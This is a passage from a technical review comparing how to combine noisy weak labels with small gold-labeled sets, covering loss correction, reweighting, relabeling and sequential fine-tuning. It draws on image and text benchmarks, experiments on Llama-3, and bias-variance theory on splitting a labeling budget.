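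That missing run would probably have come close to 80%. Forward correction improved the first stage by only 0.9 points, so the gold stage had little improvement to preserve. The *CleanNet* result also suggests that the first stage matters less after gold training. Its weights gave the first stage a lead of almost five points over Forward correction, but after fine-tuning on the gold images, the *CleanNet* model was half a point behind. The two experiments differed in other details, and *CleanNet* notes that Forward correction had more information. Forward correction used the correct class of each checked image, while the *CleanNet* method used only whether the weak label was right. Even so, 50,000 gold labels seem to make up for large differences in how well the first stage handles the noise.

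Methods that use gold images only to correct weak labels do little better than training on the gold images alone, if they beat it at all. The relabeling method MLC reached 75.8% accuracy with all 50,000 gold images, compared with 75.2% for the gold-only baseline. Meta-Weight-Net scored lower, at 73.7%, but its result is more impressive because it used only 7,000 gold images.

Loss correction may have a larger advantage when the gold set is small. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC on subsets of the 50,000 gold images, using a smaller network, ResNet-34. GLC clearly beat a method that trains a network on the gold images and blends its predictions with the weak labels, and the gap widened as the gold set shrank. But they did not compare GLC with sequential training in these experiments either.

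### How much the test conditions favored correction

Artificial noise helped the correction methods, particularly GLC, whose matrix can describe such noise exactly. On Clothing1M, where the errors also depend on the image, Forward correction gained only 0.9 points over ordinary training. But Veit and colleagues' label cleaning succeeded on real errors, so artificial noise can't explain all of the evidence for correction. Their method corrected each photograph's labels separately, so its success is better evidence for relabeling than for using a single matrix.

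More gold labels help both approaches, but they help fine-tuning more, as Ren and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Large gold sets did, however, make some correction methods possible. Veit and colleagues' cleaning network learned the errors in 6,012 classes from 40,000 gold-labeled photographs, and a developer with 50 gold-labeled reviews could not train anything similar.

Training from scratch probably mattered most. It weakened the gold-only baseline, and it also weakened sequential training because the network had not learned good features before it began to fit wrong labels. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) measured the effect by running the same methods with and without pretraining on downsized ImageNet photographs. The noise was uniform, and the scores are again areas under the error curve, so lower is better. GLC had 2,500 gold images, or 5% of the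 data.

| Dataset and starting point | No correction | Forward correction | GLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 |

Pretraining without correction beat Forward correction on a network trained from scratch. After pretraining, Forward correction made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and made results worse on CIFAR-100. GLC still helped, but its lead over no correction shrank by about 40% on both datasets. Pretraining also improved GLC more than doubling its gold images did. On CIFAR-10, doubling them lowered GLC's score only from 14.0 to 11.5.

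GLC's remaining lead overstates what it would gain over sequential training, because the uncorrected network did not use the 2,500 gold images as gold data. At the highest corruption strength, the weak labels are pure noise and an uncorrected network performs at chance. On CIFAR-10, this is an error of about 90%, which contributes about 4.5 points to the network's score of 15.9. A pretrained network fine-tuned on 2,500 gold images would do much better at that strength, but the experiment did not include one.

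Pretraining can help even without extra images or labels. In *Pre-train to Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) first trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. They then trained the network on noisy labels for ten epochs, with no gold labels. Pretraining raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% when 40% of the labels were randomly changed, and from 27.3% to 57.2% when 80% were changed. With real human errors in about 40% of the labels, accuracy rose less, from 72.7% to 78.7%.

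Larger pretrained networks resist random errors even better but remain vulnerable to errors that follow a pattern. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100. With 60% random noise and no correction, it reached 88.5% accuracy. Meta-Weight-Net, which trained a network from scratch and used 1,000 gold images, reached 58.8% at the same noise level. But the transformer reached only 61.3% when 40% of the labels were switched to specific other classes, and 64.4% when 40% were wrong in a way that depended on the image.

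Filtering the labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ahn and colleagues first trained only the last layer, so that wrong labels could not damage the pretrained features. They then repeatedly selected the examples with a low loss and fine-tuned the whole network on those. The network reached about 88% accuracy with both kinds of patterned error, without gold labels. Correction therefore still helps after pretraining, at least for artificial errors.

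On Clothing1M, the same filtering raised the transformer's accuracy only from 69.0% to 70.3%. Patrini and colleagues' older ResNet-50 had reached 75.2% by training on the 50,000 gold images alone. On real product-label errors, a newer pretrained network with a better filter therefore still fell 4.9 percentage points short of an older network trained on gold labels.

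## Direct comparisons on pretrained language models

Most of the image tests used networks trained from scratch and artificial label errors. Several later tests on text used pretrained models and weak labels from real labeling rules, which is closer to the film-review problem. In the most direct of these, by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary sequential training did about as well as methods that treat the weak labels more carefully.

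### Giving every method a gold stage

Six of their eight English datasets are classification tasks. The model has to recognize the topic of a news story (AGNews), the sentiment of a film review (IMDb) or a business review (Yelp), the kind of answer a question calls for (TREC), or the relation between two things in a sentence (SemEval, and ChemProt for chemicals and proteins). In the other two, CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes, it has to find names in a text and classify them by type. The strong model was RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters.

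The weak labels came from handwritten rules. One rule for IMDb labels a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another labels it negative if it contains "than this" or "than the film". When rules disagree, the majority decides. The labels were right for about 74% of the IMDb reviews and for 55% to 81% of the examples in the other classification datasets. Whether a rule errs depends on the wording of the text, so the noise is instance-dependent.

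The main test compared three versions of the weak stage:

- Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels.
- L2R, which uses the gold labels to weight the weak examples.
- COSINE, a self-training method, in which the model first learns from the weak labels and then from its own confident predictions. It uses gold labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models for 6,000 steps on the gold labels they had already used for validation or weighting in the first stage, so every method used the same number of gold labels. They ran each experiment five times.

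With 50 gold labels per class (500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, and only about 20 labels per class for SemEval, which had no more), plain weak training followed by gold fine-tuning matched or beat the other two methods on every task. With five labels per class, or 50 sentences for name-finding, the three methods were about level. L2R and COSINE had often been ahead before the gold stage, but plain weak training gained the most from it. L2R gained less, and with the smaller gold sets it got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that L2R had already used most of the information in the gold labels when it set the weights.

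L2R had a clearer advantage in the image tests. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning needed around 1,000 gold images to match it, whereas on the film reviews 100 gold labels were enough, and even with ten the two methods performed similarly. Pretraining is a likely reason, because weak labels do less damage to a pretrained model, so weighting them carefully helps less.

Plain fine-tuning was also much faster. One run of the weak stage took a total of about 1.7 hours across all eight datasets on a single graphics processor, compared with 4.1 hours for COSINE and 7.8 for L2R. COSINE's settings are also harder to choose well with only a handful of gold labels, because Zhu and colleagues' search ranges allowed 216 combinations for it and only nine for plain fine-tuning.

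They also tried simply mixing the weak and gold examples, either by adding the gold examples to the weak training set or by filling half of every batch with gold examples. Sequential training did better than both in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. When 100 gold film reviews are added to 20,000 weak ones, they make up only 0.5% of the training set and have almost no influence. Filling half of every batch with gold examples gives them plenty of influence, but the model keeps learning errors from the weak labels until the end of training.

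### Gold labels that contradict the weak ones

To find out why the gold stage works, Zhu and colleagues varied the agreement ratio, the share of gold examples whose weak label is also correct. Performance was best at a ratio of around 50% and dropped substantially above 70%. Gold sets in which every weak label was wrong still gave decent results on most datasets, though not on TREC.

Suppose the model has learned from the rules that "talented" means a positive review. A positive gold review containing the word teaches it almost nothing, because the error p − y is already close to zero. The example may even strengthen the shortcut. A negative review that says the film wastes its talented actors produces a large error, which the model can reduce by using the rest of the text.

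In the running example, about 80% of the weak labels are right, so a random set of 50 gold reviews would contain about 40 that agree with the weak labels and 10 that contradict them. That mix is already in the range where Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall. The developer can't easily pick a set with more contradictions, because nobody knows which weak labels are wrong until an expert has checked them. Finding 25 contradictions would take about 125 gold labels. Unless the developer can guess where the weak labels fail, the experiment is therefore more useful for explaining the gold stage than for saving money.

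### Training on the gold labels alone

Zhu and colleagues also asked how many gold labels it takes before the weak ones stop being useful. They first compared COSINE, which used the gold labels for validation, with models fine-tuned only on the same gold labels.

COSINE was ahead with fewer than about five gold labels per class. With ten per class, a model fine-tuned with LoRA beat it on three of the four text classification tasks. On the fourth, AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 per class but had fallen behind adapters, another method that trains only a small number of added weights. On the two relation tasks, fine-tuning usually caught up at 10 to 20 per class. On CoNLL-03, fine-tuning was ahead with 50 gold sentences, the smallest number tested. On OntoNotes it needed 400, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences.

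The crossover comes early partly because validation needs few labels. Beyond about 30 gold labels per class, or 200 sentences, adding more barely improved most of the weak-label methods, while a model trained directly on the gold labels kept improving.

But COSINE never trains on gold labels, so it is easier to beat than sequential training. When Zhu and colleagues added the gold stage, the weakly trained models improved, but with 50 gold labels per class they beat the gold-only baseline by less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues concluded that collecting gold labels may often be quicker and cheaper than writing and maintaining labeling rules.

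Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the experiment on the six classification datasets and got similar results. These are their accuracies with RoBERTa-base, in percent:

| Dataset (classes) | Gold-only, 5 per class | Weak, then gold, 5 per class | Gold-only, 50 per class | Weak, then gold, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (2) | 63.0 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
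| Yelp (2) | 76.7 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| AGNews (4) | 76.9 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| TREC (6) | 60.3 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| SemEval (9) | 74.7 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| ChemProt (10) | 42.0 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |

Sequential training beat noise correction by 5 to 21 points at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, the two approaches were almost level on Yelp, AGNews and TREC. Sequential training still led by six points on SemEval, which is less surprising given that the larger budget there is only about 20 labels per class.

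Fine-tuning on gold labels did not always help at the smaller budget. On IMDb, a model trained only on weak labels, with ten gold reviews used to decide when to stop, reached 81.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on those ten reviews lowered accuracy to 79.4%. The drop on AGNews was larger, from 86.3% to 82.0%. Results varied by several points from run to run, so neither drop is certain, but ten reviews may be more useful for validation than for training. The developer with 50 gold reviews has 25 per class, which is between the two budgets in the table.

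### Harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues accept these results but argue that the datasets make weak labels look less useful than they are. Most have few classes of similar size and require no special knowledge, and some of the rules are crude. They assembled a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, from harder tasks with more carefully written rules. One of them, Banking77, asks which of 77 intentions lies behind a customer's message to a bank:

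| Gold labels | Gold-only | Weak, then gold |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 |
| 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |

With 62 gold labels, some of the 77 classes have no gold example, so a model trained only on gold labels cannot learn those classes. The weak labels supply examples of them.

Rare classes cause the same problem. In a dataset of sentences from online terms of service, more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class and the rest contain eight kinds of unfair clause, so a random sample of 200 sentences contains fewer than 20 unfair clauses. With 200 gold sentences, gold-only training reached a macro-F1 of 34.7 and sequential training reached 58.2.

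Better rules also kept the weak labels useful up to a larger number of gold labels. On ChemProt, Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student with relevant expertise and rewrote some of the rules, which raised their precision from 55% to 63%. Gold-only training then needed about 1,600 gold labels to match the F1 of sequential training, up from about 800 with the old rules.

The advantage on Banking77 depends on whether one counts the gold labels used to write its rules. The rule writers consulted about 250 correctly labeled examples, which the table leaves out. A developer who starts with no rules would therefore need 312 gold labels to reach the 56.5% in the first row, whereas training on 250 gold labels alone gives 57.1%. The developer could reuse the 250 examples in the gold stage, but the rules were written to fit them, so the weak labels would be wrong on fewer of them than usual.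 Examples whose weak and gold labels agree are the least useful for correcting the model.

Weak labels are more worthwhile when the rules that produce them already exist, especially if the rules can serve more than one task. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, then labeled them with rules written to classify English requests. Models trained only on gold labels needed more than 1,000 of them in each language to match models trained first on these weak labels.

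Another option is to ask a large language model for the answer without any training. In a sample of 250 test examples per dataset, GPT-4o did well at sorting Amazon product reviews by category but poorly on the unfair clauses and on ChemProt. So GPT-4o, at least, didn't remove the need for labels in specialist fields.

### Loss correction without a sequential baseline

These experiments provide much more evidence about the value of weak labels than about whether sequential training or joint correction works better. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, only L2R uses gold labels to change how the weak ones enter training. They also ran the relabeling method MLC, but without a gold stage, and they did not include GLC, the loss correction method. Zhang and colleagues did not test any method that uses gold labels to correct weak ones.

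In *WALNUT*, Zheng, Shu and colleagues (2021) tested GLC, Meta-Weight-Net and MLC on language tasks, but they didn't compare them with training on weak labels and then gold labels. (Two of them had developed MLC.) Their benchmark has four tasks that classify whole documents, including IMDb, Yelp and AGNews, and four that tag words, mostly as parts of names. The weak labels again come from rules. The document tasks have 20 gold examples per class, and the tagging tasks have between 60 and 360 gold texts each.

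They tested several pretrained models. The table gives F1 for the two versions of RoBERTa, averaged over the four tasks of each kind.

| Training | Documents, base | Documents, large | Tagging, base | Tagging, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 71.6 | 77.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Weak labels only | 71.1 | 73.9 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| Plain mixing | 72.4 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| GLC | 69.9 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
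| Meta-Weight-Net | 71.5 | 67.6 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
| MLC | 71.9 | not tested | 67.3 | not tested |

None of the three correction methods beat plain mixing on documents. GLC did better at tagging, where it beat the gold-only baseline by five points with the smaller model. With the larger model, it scored below the baseline on average, but only because of a very low score on CoNLL-03, and it beat the baseline on the other three tagging tasks.

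Tagging probably suits GLC for two reasons. First, each gold text supplies a label for every word, so 60 medical abstracts provide nearly 14,000 labels for estimating the corruption matrix, while a document task with two classes provides 40. Second, most rules in the benchmark are fairly precise but apply to few cases, so the usual mistake is to leave part of a name unmarked, which a corruption matrix can represent well.

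The comparison was unfair to the gold-only baseline. Zheng and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the gold data in batches of 32, which is only 20 updates with 40 gold documents. Zhu and colleagues used 6,000. On Yelp, Zheng and colleagues' gold-only RoBERTa-base scored 70.2 with 40 gold reviews, while Zhang and colleagues' model reached 76.7 with ten reviews. Even so, gold labels alone gave the best averages for RoBERTa-large on both kinds of task.

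All the methods also used large gold validation sets to choose the best version of the model (2,500 reviews for IMDb and 12,000 news stories for AGNews). A developer with only 40 or 80 gold labels could not do this, so the scores are probably too high for the stated number of labels.

The document tasks that appear in both benchmarks allow a rough comparison with sequential training, since both groups used RoBERTa-base:

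| Dataset | Best of GLC, Meta-Weight-Net and MLC (20 gold per class, plus validation set) | Weak, then gold (5 gold per class) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Yelp | 69.9 | 91.5 |
| AGNews | 70.4 | 82.0 |

Sequential training looks far better, while using a quarter of the gold training labels and no separate validation set. Part of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues' models did better even when trained on weak labels alone, at 84.3% on Yelp compared with 70.4%. The figures cast doubt on a large advantage for correction on documents, but they aren't a substitute for a test under the same conditions. For tagging, where GLC was strongest, there is no comparable figure for sequential training.

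### Larger models and recent tests

Llama-3 8B has about 64 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and developers now often need labels for much larger models. Zheng and colleagues found that weak labels generally helped less as the pretrained model grew. Few-shot prompting also suggests that weak labels matter less for larger models. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a language model reached 85.9% on AGNews with four labeled examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 gold validation labels to reach 84.2%.

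Rules also make different mistakes than a small language model does. A pretrained model can often detect that a keyword rule has mislabeled a review, because the rest of the text contradicts the label. A small model uses the whole review and may go wrong only where the meaning is subtle, which could make its errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test weak labels from language models.

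As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that compares sequential training with a gold-driven correction method on a large language model at the same gold budget, though one may exist in a less visible paper. Mallen and Belrose tested sequential training on Llama-3 8B at many budgets, but not against loss correction, reweighting or relabeling. Recent studies of correction have the opposite gap:

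- Uzunoğlu and colleagues compare their trust filter with other ways of choosing weak labels, such as the weak model's confidence, agreement between two weak models, and the scores of a reward model. Their main results do not include a model trained on weak labels and then on gold ones.
- Lang and colleagues also report no gold stage after the weak one.
- Ye and colleagues tested their relabeling method on labels from five language models, against five other methods for noisy labels. The strong model, however, was a BERT classifier, and the method uses no gold labels.

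Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a simplified setting to analyze brief fine-tuning on weak labels and refinement of those labels. It proves that brief fine-tuning does not converge on the right answer however much weak data there is, and that refinement also fails to meet the paper's criteria for success. A third procedure does better in theory but is impractical. The analysis covers strategies for learning from weak labels, not how best to use a set of gold labels.

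The closest recent experiment comes from a much narrower task. *khammoon* (2026) describes a program that splits Thai text into morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. Its developers trained versions of it on labels from a large language model, either as they were or after one or two rounds of correction, and then fine-tuned each version on human labels. The scores are F1 for finding the boundaries between morphemes:

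| Language model's labels | Before human labels | After fine-tuning on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.9772 | 0.9971 |
| Corrected once | 0.9916 | 0.9970–0.9974 |
| Corrected twice | 0.9955 | 0.9970–0.9974 |

Before fine-tuning on the human labels, the model trained on uncorrected labels was about five times as far from a perfect score as the one trained on labels corrected twice. After fine-tuning, the difference almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues also found that a gold stage makes up for a worse weak stage. However, the scores are so close to 1 that they leave little room for a difference, and the experiment varies the quality of the weak labels rather than how a fixed number of gold labels is used.

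Correction did matter when the developers kept the language model's labels in the second stage. When half of the fine-tuning data had uncorrected labels, performance was 0.0043 lower than with fine-tuning on human labels alone. It was only 0.0002 lower when the labels had been corrected twice.

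## How the answer changes with the number of gold labels

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on IMDb film reviews, sequential training beat gold labels alone by 16 points with five gold labels per class, but by only two points with 50 per class. A small gold set is correct, but its results depend on which examples happen to be in it. A large weak set is less subject to chance but has systematic errors, so it adds less as the gold set grows.

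### Bias against variance

Suppose the developer only wants to estimate the share of film reviews that are positive, and the true share is 50%. Each gold label is a yes-or-no answer with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, so the average of n gold labels has a variance of σ²/n. Weak labels are unlimited, so their average has no variance. But the small model mislabels 10% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, so it labels 60% of all reviews positive. The weak estimate therefore has a bias b of 0.1, which more weak labels won't reduce.

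The developer can average the two estimates, giving weight w to the gold one and 1 − w to the weak one. The expected squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²b²

This is smallest when

w = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

The table gives this weight and the typical (root-mean-square) error of three estimates, in percentage points:

| Gold labels (n) | Best gold weight | Gold labels alone | Weighted average | Weak estimate minus its measured bias |
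|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The weak estimate alone is off by 10 points regardless of the number of gold labels, n. Gold labels alone do equally well at n = σ²/b² = 25, and their weight in the weighted average rises quickly from there. With 2,500 gold labels, the weak labels get almost no weight.

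The last column shows a simple form of joint correction. The small model also labels the gold reviews, and the developer measures how far its share of positive labels on them exceeds the experts' share, then subtracts that difference from the weak estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It is more accurate than using gold labels alone because the small model's labels match the experts' on 80% of reviews, so the difference between their labels has a variance of only 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the gold labels. The weighted average is more accurate when there are fewer than about 80 gold labels, and the corrected estimate is more accurate when there are more.

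In practice the weighted average would do somewhat worse than the table shows, because its weight depends on b, which the developer would have to estimate. With 25 gold reviews, that estimate has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as b itself.

Simply mixing 50 gold labels with 10,000 weak ones would give the gold labels only 0.5% of the weight, so the mixed estimate would be about as wrong as one from the weak labels alone.

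### From one number to a classifier

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) extends the calculation to d quantities, since a classifier has to learn many at once. The chance error of the gold labels grows in proportion to d, so a model with more left to learn needs more gold labels before it can do without weak ones. Gold labels alone match unlimited weak labels once there are about dσ²/B² of them, where B² is the squared bias summed over all d quantities.

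In this setting, the best weighted combination always beats gold labels alone, though the gain may be tiny. Jain and colleagues also trained classifiers on IMDb film reviews, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the substitute data. Weighted training did better than training on either source alone, but results from unweighted mixing could get worse as they added more substitute data. They suggest choosing the weight on held-out gold examples, which leaves fewer for training when the gold set is already small.

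An older and more general result puts a bound on the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained to minimize α times its error on n gold examples plus 1 − α times its error on m weak ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

√(d(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m)) + (1 − α)A

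Here d measures how flexible the classifier is, and A measures how far the weak data differ from the gold data. If both contain the same kind of review, A is the lowest total error a single classifier can have on the two sets of labels. With 20% of the weak labels wrong, A is at least 0.2, because a classifier that agrees with one set on a mislabeled review must disagree with the other.

Once n exceeds d/A², the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means ignoring the weak data, however much there is. In Ben-David and colleagues' illustration, d is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130 gold examples. For a linear classifier that takes 4,096 numbers from Llama-3 8B as input, with A = 0.2, the threshold would be about 102,000. In experiments on that model, the crossover was between roughly 1,000 and 4,000, so the formula can't be used to predict the actual number. Ben-David and colleagues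 note that their datasets are too small for the bound to give meaningful values.

The sharp threshold also comes from the bound. In the squared-error calculation, the harm from weak data is (1 − α)²b², which is negligible when α is close to 1, so a little weak data always helps. In the bound, the harm is (1 − α)A, which shrinks more slowly as α approaches 1 and can outweigh the benefit. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* overstates the result when it calls extra data above the threshold detrimental, because a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error.

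The general pattern held in Ben-David and colleagues' experiments, which used reviews of other products to help classify Amazon reviews of clothing. The best weight on the clothing reviews rose as their number grew. However, the labels on the other reviews were correct, so the experiments tested mismatched data, not wrong labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a crossover for a linear model trained on the labels of several weak labelers. Gold labels serve only to decide how much to trust each labeler. The advantage over gold labels alone ends near

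n ≈ σ²(d_eff − k) / R

where R is the excess error that remains under the best weighting and k is the number of weights to set. The effective dimension, d_eff, counts the directions in the model's features along which the right answer varies enough to stand out from noise. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, k = 1 and an effective dimension of 100, the crossover is about 2,500 gold labels. With an effective dimension of 10, it is about 225. Better pretraining probably lowers the effective dimension, which would explain why strong models outgrow weak labels sooner. Li and Cai's formula assumes normally distributed data, and they tested it only on synthetic examples.

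None of these formulas describes sequential training exactly. They blend two sets of answers, so including the weak set always adds its bias to the result. In sequential training, the model can use the weak labels to learn features instead, as in Robinson and colleagues' theorem, so weak labels may still help when there are enough gold labels that blending no longer does.

### Splitting a budget between weak and gold labels

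Mallen and Belrose measured the balance for sequential training on Llama-3 8B, with weak labels from Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They set the price of a gold label at a notional $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10, and tried different ways of splitting each budget. The table gives the accuracy of the best split, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks that call for common sense, along with the approximate numbers of labels it implies:

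| Budget | Weak share of labels | Gold labels | Weak labels | Sequential training (%) | Gold labels alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 1.0 | 0 | 650 | 70 | at most 56 |
| $257 | 0.9 | 135 | 1,220 | 77 | at most 63 |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | 980 | 420 | 82 | 80 |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 0 | 87 | 87 |

The last column follows from Mallen and Belrose's results with weak labels at $0.50. If the best split at that price contained no weak labels, the column gives its accuracy, which is that of gold labels alone. Otherwise, the split's accuracy is the most that gold labels alone could have reached. The label counts are rough because the shares are rounded. At $257, for example, the number of gold labels could be from about 90 to 160.

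Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes:

- In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer cannot afford enough labels of either kind to finish training. Ten weak labels are then worth more than one gold label, so the whole budget should go to weak ones.
- In the mixed regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels for the model to learn most of what they offer, but not enough gold labels to train on those alone. The best split buys many weak labels and some gold ones.
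- In the quality-dominant regime, gold labels alone are enough to bring training close to completion, and the budget should go entirely to them.

The boundaries are approximate. Averaged over five tasks, weak labels alone were best up to $64, a mixture was best at $256 and $512, and gold labels alone were best from $1,024. The table covers only three of those tasks, and at $1,025 its best split still has 30% weak labels. But sequential training's lead there is only two points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs, so different tasks or chance could change the result. Picking the best of several splits also slightly overstates sequential training's performance, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

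More weak labels could not replace the gold ones. When the price of a weak label drops to $0.01, $65 buys 6,500 of them instead of 650, but accuracy rose only from 70% to 74%. The split with about 135 gold and 1,220 weak labels reached 77%. This is what we would expect if bias rather than random error limits the weak labels. With a better weak labeler, Qwen-1.5 4B, weak labels alone did better and the mixed regime was less pronounced.

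The advantage of weak labels also depends on how well the developer uses the gold ones. When Mallen and Belrose put two labeled examples in every prompt, gold fine-tuning alone reached 73% at $257, with a standard deviation of ten points across runs. The best split reached 77%, a lead of four points, compared with at least 14 without the examples. At $1,025, the lead was one point. Much of the weak labels' value in the mixed regime may therefore come from specifying the task, which a prompt can also do.

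These boundaries apply to sequential training. Mallen and Belrose did not test joint correction, which might make better use of the same labels and shift the boundaries.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models need fewer gold labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a set of exam questions, with weak labels from an older OpenAI model that was 70% accurate. Using 256 or 1,024 gold examples elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten gold examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

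Weak labels did not help GPT-4o-mini at any budget. Size may not be the only reason. OpenAI had already trained the model to answer questions, and Mallen and Belrose used its existing output layer, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new one. Questions like those in MMLU are also common in training data. A strong model might still need many gold labels for a task whose rules it has never seen, such as applying a company's refund policy.

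As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this comparison of budgets on a strong model from 2025 or 2026. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used newer models, but their results don't locate a crossover because most of their gold labels came from other datasets. Three other studies from 2026 give partial answers.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* comes closest to testing relabeling. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 gold judgments of which of two answers is better. They then used the probe to label a much larger set of answer pairs and trained the language model on those labels. At every model size tested, training directly on gold judgments took somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to overtake this method, two to five times as many as the probe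 used. The probe began to help after about 100 gold judgments. The researchers did not train a model on the probe's labels and then on the gold ones.

The other two studies trained small BERT-type classifiers on labels from much larger language models, so the weak labeler was more capable than the model that learned from it. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, had 1,497 human labels and 11,451 from Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time. The classifiers had to recognize tweets that mention a specific threat. The scores are F1, in percent:

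| Classifier | Human labels | Llama's labels | Plain mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

Plain mixing scored below human labels alone for three of the four classifiers, although the test set has only 400 tweets and one of the gaps is negligible. Weak labels made up 88% of the mixture, which is far too much weight for biased labels when there are about 750 gold labels per class. The bias also shows in how little additional weak labels helped. With only as many of Llama's labels as there were human ones, CTI-BERT scored 92.4, and nearly eight times as many raised the score by less than a point. Kurniawan and colleagues did not try training on Llama's labels and then on the human ones.

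*Self-Train, Then Buy* reports a better result for combining weak and gold labels. To adapt a hate-speech classifier to a new dataset, the researchers started with the labels a LLaMA model was most confident about, then paid people to label the examples it was least confident about. With 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the dataset, the classifier beat the best method that used none. When there were few human labels, adding LLaMA's labels mattered much more than which examples people labeled.

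On another dataset, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.861 with 2,000 human labels, below the 0.870 of OLMo-7B, the language model that supplied the weak labels. If a developer can afford to run the larger model on every input, training a smaller one may be unnecessary.

### What each method can do at each gold budget

The table sorts the evidence by the number of gold labels per class. "Measured" marks an experimental result, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from sampling error or from results with similar numbers of gold labels.

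| Gold labels per class | Gold labels alone | Sequential training | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Measured: usually worse than weak labels with RoBERTa | Inferred: nearly all the benefit comes from the weak stage | Measured: L2R works on images when every error names one class. Inferred: too few labels for most other noise |
| 5 to 50 | Measured: far behind at 5, nearly level at 50 on most of the simpler text tasks | Measured: 5 to 21 points ahead of gold labels alone at 5 | Measured: L2R followed by a gold stage is no better than sequential training on text |
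| Hundreds | Measured: two points behind at about 500 with Llama-3 8B | Measured: at least 14 points ahead on the same budget at about 70 with Llama-3 8B | Measured: GLC usually beats plain mixing on artificial noise. Inferred: error rates are precise to about five points |
| Thousands | Measured: the best use of a budget with Llama-3 8B | Measured: weak labels still help on Clothing1M | Measured: GLC is about level with corrected training followed by gold fine-tuning on Clothing1M |

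With fewer than five gold labels per class, the developer may do better to keep them for checking the model than to train on them. Using them to estimate a corruption matrix is no safer, since with four labels per class the standard error of each entry can be as high as 25 percentage points. Mallen and Belrose reached 58% accuracy on a budget of $5, which is too small for sequential training, by prompting with weak examples and no training.

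The IMDb results suggest that the developer with 25 gold film reviews per class would gain between two and 16 points by training RoBERTa on weak labels first, compared with using gold labels alone. A stronger model would probably gain less. Loss correction is feasible with this many gold labels if the small model is about 80% accurate, but risky if its accuracy is closer to 60%.

With hundreds of gold labels per class, sampling error no longer rules out any of the methods, and the choice depends more on the kind of label error. A direct comparison of sequential training and joint correction on a large language model would be most useful with this many gold labels.

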